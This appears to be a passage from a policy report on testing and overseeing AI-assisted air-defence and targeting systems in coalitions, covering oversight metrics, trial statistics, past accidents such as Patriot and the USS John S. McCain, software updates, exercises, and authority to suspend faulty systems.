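Testers should also combine these scenarios, because *Gettysburg* faced several of them at once. Six scenarios make 15 pairs and 20 groups of three. With the six single scenarios, that is 41 cases, which a simulator can cover in a few weeks. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises US forces to presume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations, so routine tests should include a lost data link. As in the individual drills, some runs should contain a real attack and no fault.

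### What to measure

Five measures cover the main ways in which oversight can fail.

- Friends wrongly engaged: friendly tracks fired on, divided by all friendly tracks in the test.
- Threats missed: hostile tracks that nobody engaged in time, divided by all those that the crew could have engaged.
- Time to notice a fault: from the moment testers introduce it until someone reports it.
- Time to stop firing: from the first credible friendly-fire call until the last launcher has stopped.
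- Machine errors caught: wrong labels or recommendations that people reject, divided by all the wrong ones they receive.

Testers need to report the first two measures together, because a crew could avoid hitting any friendly aircraft by never firing. The last measure uses the same counts as the individual reliance drills, but for the whole crew and its allied controllers. Designers can also use it to set a target. If the computer labels 2 per cent of friendly aircraft as hostile, the crew must catch 95 per cent of those errors to limit wrongful engagements to 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft. A crew that catches 75 per cent would fire on 5 in 1,000.

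An average detection time can leave out the worst cases, in which crews never notice the fault, so testers should report undetected faults separately. If crews notice a fault after 40 seconds in seven sessions and never notice it in three others, the average is still 40 seconds.

A coalition has not stopped firing until its slowest launcher stops. If each of eight launchers has a 95 per cent chance of stopping in time, independently of the others, all eight will stop in time only 66 per cent of the time. To reach 95 per cent for the whole group, each launcher needs a chance of about 99.4 per cent.

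DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the Pentagon's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as "not yet comprehensive or mature". The 2024 manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it, which is close to what the crews of 2003 could not do. But as issued, the manual does not apply to generative AI, so a coalition would have to write its own tests for the language models that draft plans for a headquarters.

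### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that a crew has a chance *p* of wrongly engaging a friend in each trial. The chance of getting through *n* independent trials without such a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* for which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Showing that the crew's true error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. If the crew makes one mistake in *n* trials, the upper bound on the rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim needs about 4,700 trials.

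Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. In 2003 Patriot batteries hit two coalition aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about 1 in 20,000. Many of those aircraft never came near a battery, so a sortie is not equivalent to a trial. As a rough guide, though, showing a rate below 1 in 20,000 would take some 60,000 trials without a mistake. An exercise with 100 friendly flights and no mistakes gives an upper bound of 3 per cent on the error rate, about 600 times the 2003 rate.

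Testers can learn more from their trials by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose one sortie in 100 involves a friendly aircraft returning without working IFF during an attack. If 3,000 trials of that situation without an error put its error rate below 1 in 1,000, the situation would cause fewer than one loss in 100,000 sorties. If only 30 of 3,000 mixed trials include it, its error rate could still be about 10 per cent even if no errors occur. Ordinary flights would add their own risk, which testers must estimate separately.

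The trials must also be independent. Friendly tracks in the same session share a crew, a software version and perhaps a hidden fault, so their results tend to be correlated. If each session has 20 tracks and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, 3,000 tracks provide only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Testing more crews on more days therefore helps more than adding tracks to a session.

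### When operators try the software too late

Ding argues that the American military often finds faults too late because it develops software through a "waterfall" process. Officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators test it near the end, when redesign is expensive. This can produce confusing controls and leave hazards undiscovered. It can also leave known faults in place, as happened with Patriot.

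AEGIS had a problem of the first kind. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with its predecessors, pushed for the system to display how quickly an aircraft's altitude was changing. AEGIS entered service without this feature, so the crew of the *Vincennes* had to compare successive altitudes during a fight. Jaffe recalls that the Navy discussed the written software requirements with the contractor in a single meeting of a few hours.

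A Patriot failure in 1991 shows why developers need to know how soldiers will use a system. A Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after its computer had run so long that a timing error built up. Specialists had already written a correction but had not prioritized it because they doubted crews would run the computer that long without restarting it.

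In August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The ship's touch-screen navigation system let several stations take control of steering and of each propeller. While transferring propeller control to another station, a sailor accidentally transferred steering control too. The helmsman thought the steering had failed, although it was working throughout.

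Ding traces the accident to a design process that neglected operators. Crews regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid accidental rudder changes, and they ignored fault notices that were hard to read. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors experts when it modernised the system. It surveyed crews only after the collision, and they "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls.

Accident investigators put more weight on the Navy's management. *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, identifies the probable cause as weak Navy oversight, which led to poor training and procedures. The ship was also in a backup mode that removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. These explanations are compatible. Ding reports that the captain had grown used to the backup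 mode partly because some automatic functions were hard to understand. Better training might have prevented the accident, and so might controls that the captain was willing to use as intended.

Ding's contrasting case is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the United States and its partners flew out more than 120,000 people. The Air Force scheduled flights with software from its own development unit, Kessel Run, which built its tools through repeated trials with users. The 2,627 flights overwhelmed the software and caused intermittent outages. Within 12 hours, the team had made several corrections based on feedback from the operations centre, after testing them in a copy of the system.

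The Kabul case shows that a team in close contact with its users can repair software quickly, but it is weaker evidence that this method prevents accidents. It was a single mission, as Ding acknowledges, and the software scheduled aircraft and did not control weapons. The other three cases in the study were all accidents, and all four cases were American. A stronger test would compare accident rates across many systems built with each method, including waterfall systems that never had a serious accident.

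Early trials with operators are a sensible precaution because they cost little compared with rebuilding a finished system. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends testing during development whether operators' trust is calibrated and how well they work with the machine, to avoid "costly rework". CSET's *Beyond Targeting* calls for feedback from operations to reach software engineers. In a coalition, that feedback should also come from allied crews, who may use the same controls under different rules.

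### When the software or the coalition changes

Quick corrections make testing harder because trial results apply only to the version that the crews used, with the sensors, traffic and allies they had at the time. If an update changes how the computer classifies slow aircraft after 3,000 clean trials, and crews then complete 300 clean trials with the new version, those 300 alone put the upper bound on its failure rate at 1 per cent, ten times the old bound. The earlier trials still count only as far as engineers can show that the update could not have affected their results.

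Updates may also become more frequent. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. Testers can keep up by automatically running all 3,000 old tracks through the new version. If 40 get a different label, crews can concentrate on similar cases. Rerunning tracks won't show how crews react to a new warning or button, so changes to displays or controls still need trials with people.

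For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, DoD (2023) requires tests of changed software to confirm that critical safety features still work. New operating modes may need separate tests. The military service or agency that owns a weapon must also monitor the weapon's operating environment for changes that require more testing. A radar tested over open sea may perform differently near a busy airport, even if its software has not changed.

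Adding an ally also changes the system. Eight countries have 28 links between pairs, and a ninth country adds eight more. Testing every pair is not enough, because in the earlier example of the mislabelled jet, each exchange between two countries could have worked as designed, and the error became convincing only when it passed through a third. Tests should therefore follow a wrong label, and its correction, through at least three national systems.

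### What recent exercises tested

Several exercises in 2026 tested parts of this. *Pitch Black 2026 tests coalition interoperability and capabilities* (Janes, 2026) covers one in Australia. In the American exercise Valiant Shield, Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat flew with coalition aircraft, which Boeing calls a first for an aircraft of its kind (Australian Defence Magazine, *Boeing Ghost Bat participates in US exercise*, 2026). *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) describes a NATO event in Latvia that demonstrated networked targeting. In December, Ruitenberg reported on a European effort, led by the French company Thales, to share tactical data between forces (*EU project to link battlefield sensors advances after 8-nation live test*, 2026).

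The US Navy's Gray Flag exercise is closest in purpose to the tests a coalition needs. According to Seapower Magazine's *EXERCISE Gray Flag* (2026), aircraft flew more than 750 sorties to expose integration problems before crews met them on deployment. A similar warning about their IFF could have helped *Gettysburg*'s crew.

But a working connection and a count of sorties don't show how many friendly tracks crews fired on, how long they took to notice a fault, or how many machine errors they caught. The published results of the DASH planning trials also omit the number of machine errors caught. Allies may have good reason to keep such figures secret, because an enemy could exploit a battery whose crew is known to be slow to notice a failed link. They should still share a battery's figures with every country whose aircraft fly near it.

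Even complete figures from an exercise may be too optimistic. During Talisman Sabre 2025, allied forces used an AI tool that combines sensor data. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* warns that such trials may overstate readiness if they lack the stress and unpredictability of combat. Organisers could let a separate team choose the faults and keep them secret from the commanders as well as the crews.

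### Signs that oversight has become nominal

A system that passed its tests can lose effective oversight once people get used to it. The warning levels below are illustrative.

| Sign | Warning level |
|---|---|
| Near-total approval | Staff reject 2 of 1,000 recommendations, but a sample suggests that 30 are wrong |
| Too little time to read | Operators approve in 3 seconds when the evidence takes 12 seconds to read |
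| No extra time for hard cases | Staff spend as long on a clear target as on one with conflicting reports |
| Planted errors get through | A crew accepts more than 5 of 20 wrong labels in a drill |
| No independent evidence | Asked straight afterwards, an approver can cite only the computer's label |
| Routine workarounds | Crews mute alerts or use a backup mode every day, as on the *McCain* |

Staff should approve most outputs from a very accurate system, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove weak oversight. An approval rate higher than the system's accuracy is alarming. In the first row, staff made only two rejections, so they caught at most 2 of about 30 errors, or 7 per cent.

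Review times need the same kind of comparison. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Cooper's statement that AI can turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds". That speed is useful if the software saves time on searching and sorting. If the seconds include the human review, somebody should check whether the reviewer had time to read the evidence.

Staff can also spend a long time on a decision the software has largely made for them. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes how a person may formally authorise force after the system has framed the choice. A headquarters can check for this by counting how often reviewers add a target or plan of their own, or choose one the software ranked low. If that never happens in several hundred decisions, the headquarters should test whether reviewers are considering anything beyond the software's top-ranked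 options.

### Who should restrict or suspend the system

The battery commander or the head of the targeting cell should act first, because they can see the problem soonest. They should be able to restrict the system without asking permission, for example by requiring human approval for all slow aircraft or by halving the number of targets staff review per hour. If the same warning sign appears in several units, the coalition's air defence commander should restrict the system in all of them. Each country should also be able to withdraw its own data and weapons.

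Commanders under attack may be reluctant to switch off a system they rely on. An independent test officer should therefore have the power to suspend a software version or a crew's qualification. This officer should not answer to the programme's manager or to anyone judged by the number of targets struck. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and a continuous cycle of certification, which would give the officer regular opportunities to use that power.

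The test officer also needs authority over training. After the Patriot software test, the Army required recovery plans for faulty equipment, but its independent evaluator could not order the training commands to correct poor training. Daniels likewise calls for clearer authority over AI systems throughout their life. In a coalition, the allies' agreement should give the test officer access to every contingent's logs and the right to a written answer by a fixed date.

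A restriction should apply only to the decisions the fault affects, unlike the Air Force's blanket withdrawal of Patriot's engagement authority in 2003. If crews approve every label the system gives slow aircraft, the commander can end automatic fire against those aircraft and keep it for ballistic missiles. If nobody can tell which decisions are affected, a full suspension is safer, provided another system covers the gap.

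The 2024 manual calls for the ability to send automatic alerts, disengage a faulty system, and return to an earlier version. Reverting is often the quickest fix, but the older version may lack current IFF codes or a link to an ally who joined later. Crews should practise reverting before they need to. Before the system returns to full use, they should repeat the scenario that exposed the fault, and someone other than the engineers who repaired it should approve the result. Every ally with aircraft in the area should know which version is running before the launchers return to automatic mode.
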